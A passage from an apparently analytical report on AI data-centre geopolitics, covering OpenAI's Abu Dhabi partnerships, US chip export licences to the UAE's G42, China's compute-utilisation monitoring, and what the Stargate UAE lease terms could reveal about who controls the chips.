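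OpenAI presumably wants capacity mainly for services and research, but it may also want Emirati money. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), it signed agreements in November with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies while regional funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a $20–30 billion financing round. OpenAI agreed to use the campus more than a year before those talks, but possible investment could still affect how much capacity it takes. The test is whether it would rent as much in Abu Dhabi if the funds declined to invest. Oracle's motives are simpler, because it makes money by running data centres for customers like OpenAI.

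The US government isn't buying compute here, so the evidence of its motives is in the licences. The Commerce Department described the 2025 approvals as promoting American dominance in AI, and reportedly held back chips until the UAE made progress on its promised investments in the United States. According to Just Security, the July rule was probably also a reward for Emirati support in the war. It adds that G42's royal chairman had earlier bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. The timing doesn't prove that the stake influenced the licences, and physical evidence couldn't prove it either.

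### Data that would settle disputed cases

Most of these disputes persist because the useful data exists but isn't public:

| Disputed point | Data that would settle it | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a site idle or unfinished? | Commissioning records, count of working chips, metered electricity | Operator and grid company |
| Is the owner holding chips back? | Rental offers and refusals for each type of chip | Owner and brokers |
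| Do the chips train models or serve users? | Job logs | Developer or cloud operator |
| Who gets the chips in a crisis? | Priority and termination clauses | Landlord, tenant and their lenders |
| Did subsidies cause a Chinese project? | Grant, land and electricity agreements | Provincial governments |
| Who uses G42's chips? | Shipping and customer records | G42, Nvidia and the US Commerce Department |

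China's government could answer much of the question about idle centres by publishing utilisation by province and chip type. Its national monitoring platform covers about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. Outsiders could then see whether idle chips are obsolete, badly placed or deliberately kept back, though the worst-run centres may be among the 28% that haven't connected. The official total at the end of March is equivalent to only about 1.9 million H100s, roughly half of what a 15% share of the world's compute would imply. Either China's share has fallen or the count leaves out a lot of chips.

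The Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE and could ask where the chips went. But Just Security points out that the limits on Chinese customers' remote access came from export licences, which approved buyers no longer need. American officials may therefore know less in 2027 about who uses G42's chips than they did in 2025.

The Stargate UAE lease would reveal more about motives than satellite images would. If it lets the Emirati government take over capacity in an emergency, national control matters more than the public terms suggest. If it requires OpenAI to pay for years whether or not it uses the chips, G42 is acting as an ordinary landlord. OpenAI might have to disclose the lease's main terms if it goes public, as SpaceX and Anthropic had to do for their deal when they filed to list their shares.
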